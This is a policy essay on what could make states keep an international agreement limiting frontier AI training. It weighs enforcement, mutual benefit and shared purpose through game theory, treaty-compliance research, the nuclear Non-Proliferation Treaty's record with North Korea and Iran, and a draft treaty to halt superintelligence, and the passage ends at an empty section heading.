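# Enforcement, mutual benefit and shared purpose as bases for international AI agreements

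## Three reasons why states keep agreements

An international agreement on frontier AI would commit governments to limit, inspect or share the training of the most capable AI models. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such agreements since 2023. Many of these drafts start from the worry that, without cooperation, competition will push each state to neglect safety.

International agreements have long lacked the courts and police that enforce contracts within a country. No one can compel the United States or China to keep a promise it has come to regret, so a limit on AI training needs some other reason to hold. States might fear what others would do to a violator, value what the agreement brings them, or want what it is meant to achieve.

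### What an AI agreement would limit

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters using large amounts of data. *Inference* means running a trained model. *Frontier training* means training at or near the highest capability yet reached, and most proposals measure it by the amount of computation it takes. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation above which governments would monitor, license or forbid training.

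*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals and found compute thresholds that differ by a factor of ten thousand, from 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, proposed by the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10<sup>25</sup>, proposed by the campaign group PauseAI. Drafters like to use compute because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can count the chips and suppliers can withhold them. But compute is a rough measure of danger. More training compute tends to bring more capability, but this is only an observed regularity, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. Any fixed threshold therefore becomes outdated, and Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet at least once a year to revise theirs. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the initial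 training run or to include later improvements and inference, which affects what counts as a violation.

AI is also a *dual-use technology* because its harmless and dangerous uses rely on the same equipment or knowledge. A cluster of chips that can train a model for drug discovery can train one for breaking into networks. Parts of AI are *diffuse*, meaning that many actors can obtain and use them, often in places that are hard to find. A very large training cluster is hardly diffuse, but an *open-weight model* is extremely diffuse because anyone can download and run its parameters.

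### The three bases and how to tell them apart

If a state has promised to stay below a compute threshold, what would it lose by secretly crossing it, and who would impose that loss?

An agreement rests on *enforcement* if other states would deliberately penalize a state for breaking it, for example with sanctions, the seizure of chips or the use of force. It rests on *mutual benefit* if the violator would instead lose what the agreement gives it, including the other side's restraint. For that to happen, the other parties only have to stop doing their part. The simplest form of this is *reciprocity*, where each party restrains itself only while the others do. Some states may also lose something even if nobody notices the breach, because they want the outcome that the rule protects or believe the rule is right. For them, the agreement rests on *shared purpose*.

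The test is harder to apply in borderline cases. Expelling a member from a club is as deliberate as imposing sanctions, but it falls under mutual benefit because the member loses the club's benefits. Cutting off trade unrelated to the agreement falls under enforcement.

The division comes from the broader study of social order. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd separated three reasons why an actor might obey a rule: coercion, self-interest and legitimacy. On his account, coercion leaves an actor worse off than before, whereas an actor that complies from self-interest ends up better off than it would with any other available choice. Legitimacy is the actor's own belief that it ought to obey a rule or institution, because of either the rule's content or how the rule came about. Hurd was criticizing colleagues who took coercion and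 self-interest for granted in world politics but left out legitimacy, although scholars of domestic politics readily use all three.

Shared purpose is broader than Hurd's legitimacy because it covers both states that feel bound by a rule and states that want the result but feel no duty at all. For example, a government might be convinced that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, would escape the control of whoever built it. That government has a reason not to build superintelligence, whatever it thinks of the treaty or the body that drafted it. Hurd would probably classify this reason as interest. But the two kinds of state are alike in the way that matters most for an AI agreement, since both would keep complying after the inspectors had left.

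The three bases are harder to tell apart in practice than to define. According to Hurd, an order that rests on coercion should show heavy spending on surveillance and poor compliance whenever the enforcer isn't watching. Under self-interest, members keep recalculating and stand ready to leave when something better turns up. Under legitimacy, compliance becomes a habit, and breaking a rule takes special thought. But while all goes well, states comply in all three cases, so the bases look the same from outside. Leaders' stated reasons don't settle the question either, because leaders like to appear as good international citizens or as hard-headed operators, depending on the audience. Hurd reviews five methods of identifying the motive and finds none conclusive. He also expects the bases to mix and to change over time, as when a rule that began in coercion or self-interest later acquires legitimacy.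 The best evidence therefore tends to come when a penalty lapses, a benefit shrinks or a secret breach becomes possible.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

How much an agreement must do to keep both sides complying depends on which outcome each side most prefers. Two simple games from game theory illustrate this. In both, governments A and B each choose whether to limit frontier training or to race. The illustrative numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's number first.

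In the *prisoner's dilemma* each government would most like to race while the other holds back.

| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B limits (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get from joint restraint. Trust does not help, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by racing.

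A penalty can change the result. If the numbers are treated as amounts, A gets exactly 1 more from racing than from limiting, whatever B does. If a breach draws a penalty of size *P* with probability *d*, a state that weighs only expected gains is deterred when *d* × *P* is greater than 1. *P* must therefore exceed 2 if half of all breaches are detected and penalized, and 10 if only one in ten is.

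The same sum shows how verification differs from enforcement, though proposals often treat them as one. *Verification* means finding out whether the parties keep the rules, and it raises *d*. Enforcement supplies *P*. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, perfect inspection deters nobody if there is no penalty, and neither does a severe penalty if the breach will never be detected.

Reciprocity can also sustain an agreement if the two sides face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose B limits for as long as A does and races for good once A has cheated. If A cheats, it gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, when it gets 2 instead of 3. Cheating therefore leaves A worse off if A cares enough about the later years and B discovers the breach soon enough. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes that this repeated prisoner's dilemma has shaped most work on international institutions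 since the mid-1980s. In that work, institutions supply information about who is complying so that states can enforce agreements through reciprocity and reputation.

The *assurance game* differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that each government's two best outcomes have changed places.

| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side now likes joint restraint best, and neither wants to cheat on a partner that is keeping the rule. They may still end up racing if they lack confidence in each other, because a government that expects the other to race is better off racing too (a payoff of 2 rather than 1). If A thinks B will limit with probability *p*, limiting is worth 1 + 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so limiting is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. Verification can be enough without punishment, because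 it lets each side see that the other is holding back.

Much of the argument over AI treaties is implicitly about which table applies. Officials who expect the first country with far more capable AI to gain a lasting advantage have the preferences in the first table, the prisoner's dilemma. Officials who expect an uncontrolled system to endanger its own builders have those in the second, the assurance game. The second table applies only if both governments have its preferences. If A has them but B has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma, B races whatever A does, and A, foreseeing this, races as well.

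Preferences can change, however. Hurd notes that actors who have internalized a rule may come to see cooperation as in their own individual interest. In terms of the tables, shared purpose can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But neither side can tell from shared purpose alone whether the other's preferences have really changed, so inspectors are useful even to governments with a common aim.

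### Do states comply anyway?

So far the states have been cold calculators. The lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, doubt that this is a useful picture of how treaties work. They start from the assumption that states have a general propensity to comply, and they are candid that it is an assumption: nobody could verify it statistically, any more than one could verify the opposite view that states break treaties whenever it suits them. (How, they ask, should one score Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait?)

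They give three reasons why states keep agreements. First, deciding afresh whether to comply takes time and staff, so a bureaucracy with a rule on its books usually follows it. Second, states don't have to sign agreements that don't serve their interests, and long negotiations also lead them to change their view of what those interests are. Third, governments feel some obligation to obey the law, which would explain why they take such trouble over the wording of agreements.

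Chayes and Chayes think that states rarely cheat deliberately, and that when a state falls short, the cause is usually ambiguous language, a lack of capacity, or the time that social and economic change takes. Their point about capacity applies well to AI. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only states run such tests. To cut sulphur dioxide, a government has to change the conduct of power companies and drivers, which requires a whole domestic system of rules. A compute threshold falls somewhere between these cases, because companies do the training but relatively few of them train frontier models. A threshold can also be ambiguous, since it is unsettled whether inference counts towards it, and two honest governments could therefore accuse each other of cheating.

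If this diagnosis is right, an AI agreement needs clear drafting, technical help and a good procedure for resolving disputes far more than it needs sanctions. Chayes and Chayes regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but reject the conclusion that enforcement therefore matters little. They imagine a school board member checking whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She compares mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, with mistakes at fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She finds few in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom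 spend years negotiating rules that they expect one another to break, so high compliance may only show that the treaties require little of them.

The punishment needed to sustain an agreement can depend on its *depth*, which "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" defines as how far the agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The paper models two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent and can punish cheating by suspending the deal. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures are specific to the model, but deeper agreements should require a larger loss for the violator wherever the underlying game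 is a prisoner's dilemma.

That loss need not come from sanctions. Downs and colleagues count suspending a treaty as enforcement, but by the test above it is reciprocity, a form of mutual benefit. Their result concerns how much a violator must stand to lose, not whether the loss comes from enforcement or mutual benefit.

The cases Downs and colleagues cite fit their argument fairly well. The first two strategic arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union were easy to keep. The first, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at about the existing level, and its successor allowed the number of warheads and bombs to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Oil pollution at sea is a better test, because the rules changed while the problem stayed the same. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged oil at many times the legal limit. Governments then switched to requiring separate ballast tanks,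 which an inspector can see, and ports gained the power to detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate. A day in detention cost the operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Because detection and penalties improved together, the case does not show how much each contributed, and Downs and colleagues, who call the two complementary, do not try to separate them.

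They acknowledge a weakness in their argument. It depends on states really facing prisoner's dilemmas, and nobody can observe a government's preferences directly. They also have to explain the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War, which cut arsenals deeply without any provisions for enforcement. They discount these treaties because the Soviet political system was vanishing at the time. That is reasonable, but it implies that a change in what a state wanted achieved something that no penalty had. Elsewhere they credit changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas with more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but they object that governments do not know how to bring about such changes deliberately.

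This dispute matters a great deal for frontier AI. A duty to report large training runs would be shallow, and the optimism of Chayes and Chayes might well be justified. A halt to frontier training would be among the deepest agreements possible, because states and companies would have to give up what they are competing for. The good average record of treaties is very weak evidence that they would comply.

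### What the statistics can add

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) applies methods from epidemiology to the question. Over ten years, the team went through 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, according to an article for Democracy Without Borders by Steven Hoffman, who led the work. Only 82 were good enough to include in a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate studies. The analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, the team told the magazine Nautilus.

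Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security did not. The team also compared four features of treaty design: enforcement mechanisms, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. The Global Strategy Lab, Hoffman's research group, reports that only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were associated with greater effectiveness. Yet the treaties that had an impact worked through socialisation and norms more than through longer-term legal processes, which is hard to explain by fear of punishment alone.

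This appears to favour Downs over Chayes, but a treaty can be ineffective even when every party complies with it. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention the whaling convention, whose members kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

The finding on enforcement is also a correlation, so the orchestra problem applies to it too. Governments may accept sanctions mainly where they already intend to comply, or where cheating is easy to detect and answer, and such treaties might have done well without sanctions. Verification may still be useful despite the weak result for transparency, because inspection may matter only where someone is ready to act on what it finds, and an average across treaties would hide that. The enforcement category also combines financial sanctions, which are a penalty, with expulsion, which takes away the benefits of membership,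 so the result does not show which of the two an AI agreement should rely on. The success of trade and finance treaties is some evidence for taking away benefits, because a country can usually withhold market access from a partner that cheats while still trading with everyone else. Restraint in AI training is harder to withhold from one state alone, because a government that resumes training in response to one violator also resumes it against every other party.

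## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: a bargain backed by penalties

The first serious plan to control nuclear weapons relied heavily on enforcement. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and license the harmless ones. It would control uranium from the mine onwards, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch expected ownership to make inspection easy. He explained in his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that if only the authority may run a dangerous plant, anyone else who runs one is plainly breaking the rules, and inspectors need not work out what the plant is for. This was a way around the dual-use problem, although Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous and harmless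 work would move and that someone would have to keep redrawing it.

Most of this came from a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had sent President Truman in March. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) points out that Baruch went much further by adding automatic punishment. He wanted penalties fixed in advance, and he wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto in nuclear cases. He argued that the Council could not spend time debating, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

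The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse. It was heavily outnumbered at the UN, so the veto was its main protection against punishment by a majority friendly to Washington. The order of events was just as bad for Moscow, because the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls and penalties were working. Soviet mines and plants would therefore come under foreign control while the Americans still had the only bombs. Soviet diplomats wanted a ban on the weapons first, though according to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, they later offered to let the ban and the controls begin together. It is unclear whether any version would have satisfied them. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov following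 the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable.

On 30 December, ten members of the commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, objected that removing the veto violated the UN Charter, according to Peter Kihss's report from the time, which appears in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Other delegates had been privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic" since Baruch's speech, according to TIME's *Faces to the Sun*. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

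Baruch had asked the Soviet Union to help build a system for punishing it before the United States had given anything up. In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, Moscow faced the outcome worth 1, where it holds back and the other side does not. Any AI treaty that lets the leading country keep its best models until inspectors are in place would put the second-place country in much the same position.

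### What the 1968 treaty exchanges

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, does not include international ownership. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and divides them into two groups. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to help others get them and, under Article VI, to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors verify that it is complying. In return, it keeps its right to peaceful nuclear technology and can expect help developing it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

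For many states, the treaty's largest benefit may be that their neighbours also promise not to build nuclear weapons. As in the assurance game, two rivals that would each build a bomb only if the other did can both go without one, as long as each can see that the other is keeping its promise.

The treaty contains no penalty for a breach, so any penalty has to come from individual governments or from the Security Council, where the five recognized nuclear powers hold the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. A party can also leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests.

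### How inspectors count nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the inspections, which it calls *safeguards*. They are possible because a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither can be mined. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent. Raising the proportion takes an enrichment plant, while making plutonium takes a reactor and a plant to extract it from the used fuel. Inspectors can weigh the resulting material and identify it by its radiation. Nuclear material also can't be duplicated, so a theft of 10 kg of plutonium leaves the store 10 kg short, whereas copying an AI model's parameters leaves the original unchanged.

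A state begins by declaring its nuclear sites and material. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Under the current rule, a state must send the agency the design of a new facility as soon as it decides to build it. The older rule let it wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, by which time the plant would be nearly finished.

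Accounting comes next, and it works like a shop's stocktaking:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

A store that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should end the year with 110 kg. If inspectors find 101 kg, 9 kg is missing. But every measurement has some error. If a plant handles 1,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its accounts can be off by 10 kg even when nobody has stolen anything.

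Whether 9 kg matters depends on the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It differs from the critical mass because it allows for losses in manufacturing. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reproduces the agency's values. Each material also has a *detection time*, the longest time a diversion of that amount should go unnoticed.

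| Material | Significant quantity | Usual detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The detection times roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency makes the worst-case assumption that the state has already built its secret workshops, practised with substitute materials and tested the rest of the bomb. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. At 60 percent, that is about 265 kg of uranium-235. Dividing by the agency's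 25 kg gives the figure often reported in the news, a little over ten bombs if Iran enriched the uranium further.

Inspectors then visit to check the state's records against the material, take samples, compare buildings with their declared designs, and install seals and cameras. These checks cover only what the state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the agency adopted the *Additional Protocol*, which gives it more information and access to places a state has not declared. States can choose whether to accept it. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) reports that for 46 countries that had full safeguards but no protocol in force, the agency concluded only that their declared material remained in peaceful use and could not rule out undeclared material.

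If a state falls short of its obligations, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can vote to find it in non-compliance. The agency's Statute says that the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board has decided for itself when to do so. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion column, counts three times the Board put off reporting Iran. Until a case reaches the Council, the process consists of verification. To impose a penalty, the Council needs nine votes and no veto from its five permanent members, which rarely agree.

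### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. Inspectors arrived in 1992 and found almost at once that their samples did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. Two years later the United States offered a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

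The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test, fourteen years after the first discrepancy. It has tightened them several times since, but North Korea still has its weapons. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA could not apply safeguards there from the end of 2002 until July 2007 and has applied none since April 2009. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty as legitimate. This has done North Korea little harm. By May 2026, the treaty's members could not even agree to mention its nuclear programme at their review conference. The chair dropped the paragraph about it, apparently because Russia objected, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

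The most dangerous time for North Korea was probably before its first nuclear test. Once a state has nuclear weapons, a penalty severe enough to force it to give them up may start a war that nobody wants. Enforcement therefore has to come early, when the evidence is weakest and reluctant governments can most easily justify waiting.

### Iran under sanctions, a deal and bombs

Iran has faced nearly every form of pressure the system offers. In 2006 the IAEA Board reported it to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared work. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Council told Iran to halt certain activities and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when it did not. Iran kept enriching uranium, but in 2015 it made a deal with the United States and five other powers. Iran would enrich to no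 more than 3.67 percent and allow much closer inspection, and in return the UN would suspend its sanctions.

Sanctions may well have brought Iran to the table, but mutual benefit was mostly what kept it to the deal afterwards, as the next few years showed fairly clearly. The United States left in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) said it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime.

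On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. No treaty body had authorized the attacks, and Israel is not a party to the treaty. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

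UN sanctions returned that September under a provision of the Security Council resolution that had endorsed the 2015 deal. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany made the complaint. Six resolutions are now in force again, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), and they require Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether. This procedure came close to the punishment without a veto that Baruch had asked for. But Russia and China consider the sanctions invalid, and sanctions do much less when two of the target's largest partners ignore them.

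Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. In September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on Iran. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and almost immediately the agency and Iran disagreed about whether it allowed inspections before a final deal, according to NPR's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran* (2026). On 9 September the Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto Council resolutions.

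The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that in mid-November the agency still could not say where the 440.9 kg was or whether it had survived. The agency had also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that Iran, Russia and China declared that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended and Iran received credible guarantees against new ones. Inspectors had been able to visit the Bushehr power station, but not the sites that matter most.

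In the formula given earlier, deterrence depends on the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. The strikes were a very large penalty, but they also ended most of the detection. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily. They have now gone about seventeen months without checking material whose detection time is one month. The bombing may still have delayed an Iranian weapon, perhaps by years, but nobody outside Iran can know. It has also given other governments a reason to hesitate before telling inspectors where all their nuclear sites and material are. Iran already accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover.

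### Why most states never tried

North Korea and Iran are only two of 191 countries, too few to judge the treaty by. Counting the other 189 as successes would also be misleading, because most had no nuclear-armed rival, no reactor and no wish for a bomb. The treaty required almost nothing of them, so they resemble the school orchestras in the last section that had switched to easier pieces.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this by estimating how inclined each government was to join such treaties and adjusting for that when comparing members with non-members. They found that states that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple count, though it depends on how well a statistical model can infer what governments privately wanted.

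Penalties also look more effective once we count the states that never started weapons programmes. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that the United States made its threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, and that governments which depended on it for trade or protection then stayed away from such programmes. The states that went ahead were isolated and had little to lose. Sanctions therefore seem to fail when they are imposed, because the record of their use leaves out the states that the threat deterred. I find no better explanation for the contrast between North Korea and states such as Taiwan, which gave up its programme under American pressure.

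Alliances also rely partly on penalties to discourage proliferation. In the 1970s, the United States warned South Korea and Taiwan that they would lose its support if they pursued nuclear weapons. But an ally that trusts an American promise of protection also has less need for a bomb, even if no one threatens to penalise it for building one. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that states with such guarantees were less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

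The treaty offers civilian nuclear help to states that give up nuclear weapons, and that help includes some of the knowledge needed to build them. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann found that countries which received such help were more likely to begin weapons programmes later, especially if they faced a military threat. An AI agreement that rewarded its members with chips or advanced models would run the same risk.

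The remaining factor, the norm against nuclear weapons, is the hardest to measure. Finke suggests that governments accepted unprecedented inspections because they considered nuclear war an unacceptable risk to humanity or to their own citizens. This is plausible, and it may account for part of the effect that Fuhrmann and Lupu attribute to the treaty. But few governments have had to follow the norm when they could build a bomb, seemed to need one for their security and would have faced no objection from allies.

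Penalties and guarantees thus seem to be the main reasons that states in the difficult cases did not acquire nuclear weapons, and they worked where a state depended on the country making the threat or the promise. This is discouraging for frontier AI, since the United States and China lead the field and neither depends on the other the way Taiwan depended on Washington.

### The complaint that the treaty is unequal

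Many non-nuclear states complain that they have kept their side of the bargain and the nuclear powers have not. Since 1970, the treaty has required the five nuclear powers it recognizes to negotiate towards disarmament, but all five still have nuclear weapons. Inspection is also unequal, because non-nuclear members must place all their nuclear material under safeguards while the five volunteer selected facilities, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains.

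Defenders of the treaty can reply that it did not create the inequality. Five states already had nuclear weapons in 1968, and they would not have signed a treaty that required them to disarm at once. A non-nuclear country also gains from its neighbours' restraint, even if the nuclear powers never disarm. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, thinks this arrangement cannot last. According to the United Nations, she told reporters in May 2026 that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume they could neglect their own promises while other states kept theirs.

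She was speaking after the treaty's Review Conference had, for the first time, failed three times in a row to agree on a final document. The immediate obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on it, while Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its facilities. The old complaint about disarmament also resurfaced. The United States, Russia and China criticized one another over their arsenals and over arms talks, yet Flatoff and Kimball describe all five nuclear powers working together to strip the draft of specific commitments to reduce their weapons. The text lost its references to the urgency of disarmament and to a halt in producing material for bombs. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to both the Iran war and the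 nuclear powers' resistance to serious talks on disarmament.

The treaty remains legally in force, and despite the resentment, only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving. This partly supports the view that members value what they get from one another. Iran may become the second. Its lawmakers have drafted a withdrawal bill, and in late November a senior member of parliament said they were ready to pass it as soon as the leadership decided, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026). Ebrahim Rezaei, the spokesman for the parliament's security committee, had already explained why in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, saying that membership had brought Iran no benefit and had not protected it from attack by nuclear powers.

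## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence: enforcement by a coalition

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, drafted a treaty to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. People could go on using existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) models its preamble on that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and keeps the right to withdraw after "extraordinary events". Unlike the NPT, which sets no penalties of its own, the draft includes penalties that go as far as military attack.

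The United States and China would run the coalition as the first members of its Executive Council, which could take no initiative unless both agreed. Each could also veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the inspectors and experts who would do the daily work. Other countries would have no vote, even on amendments, until the Council invited them to join it. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as realistic, arguing that no AI agreement could work without these two countries and that a small council can change the rules quickly. The draft therefore gives each founder a veto, which Baruch had wanted to take away from the great powers.

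### What members would give up

The draft forbids any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. From 10<sup>22</sup> up to that limit, a developer must open its code and data to inspectors, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both of whom must be at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP covers further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments could not stop people from running these models, but they could forbid large modifications.

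Developers had already trained models above the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP when it was proposed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues, who describe their numbers as guesses, chose a low limit because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will make a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP model more capable by the time any treaty takes effect.

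At a realistic pace, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 16 of them would need 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. They would reach the 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in Miotti and Wasil's proposal in about 18 hours, and PauseAI's 10<sup>25</sup> in 20 years.

The draft also sets its hardware threshold at sixteen H100-equivalents. Any larger cluster must be in a declared, monitored facility. Smaller ones may stay where they are, since few violators would wait two years for a single training run. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no hobbyists. Scher (2025) had proposed a threshold of eight chips in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and he and his co-authors accept that the threshold may have to return to eight.

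None of these limits would stay effective for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, it would fall 81-fold in four years, and a training run that had taken 16 chips two years would take them nine days. The draft therefore also requires members to control or ban research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread over many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue.

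To verify the research ban, officials from the two founders would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Monitoring the leading companies would be manageable, since they employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a handful of them with ordinary computers could develop a new approach without attracting attention. Scher called verification of the ban one of the plan's weak points.

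Tracking scientists also gives governments powers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this but consider the alternative worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. Their comparison will persuade only people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone else would see the surveillance as having certain drawbacks for a speculative benefit.

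Under the draft treaty's trade rules, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both founders, because a country might join, use the equipment to build chip factories and then leave. Exporters could not normally sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement.

### Finding the chips and checking their use

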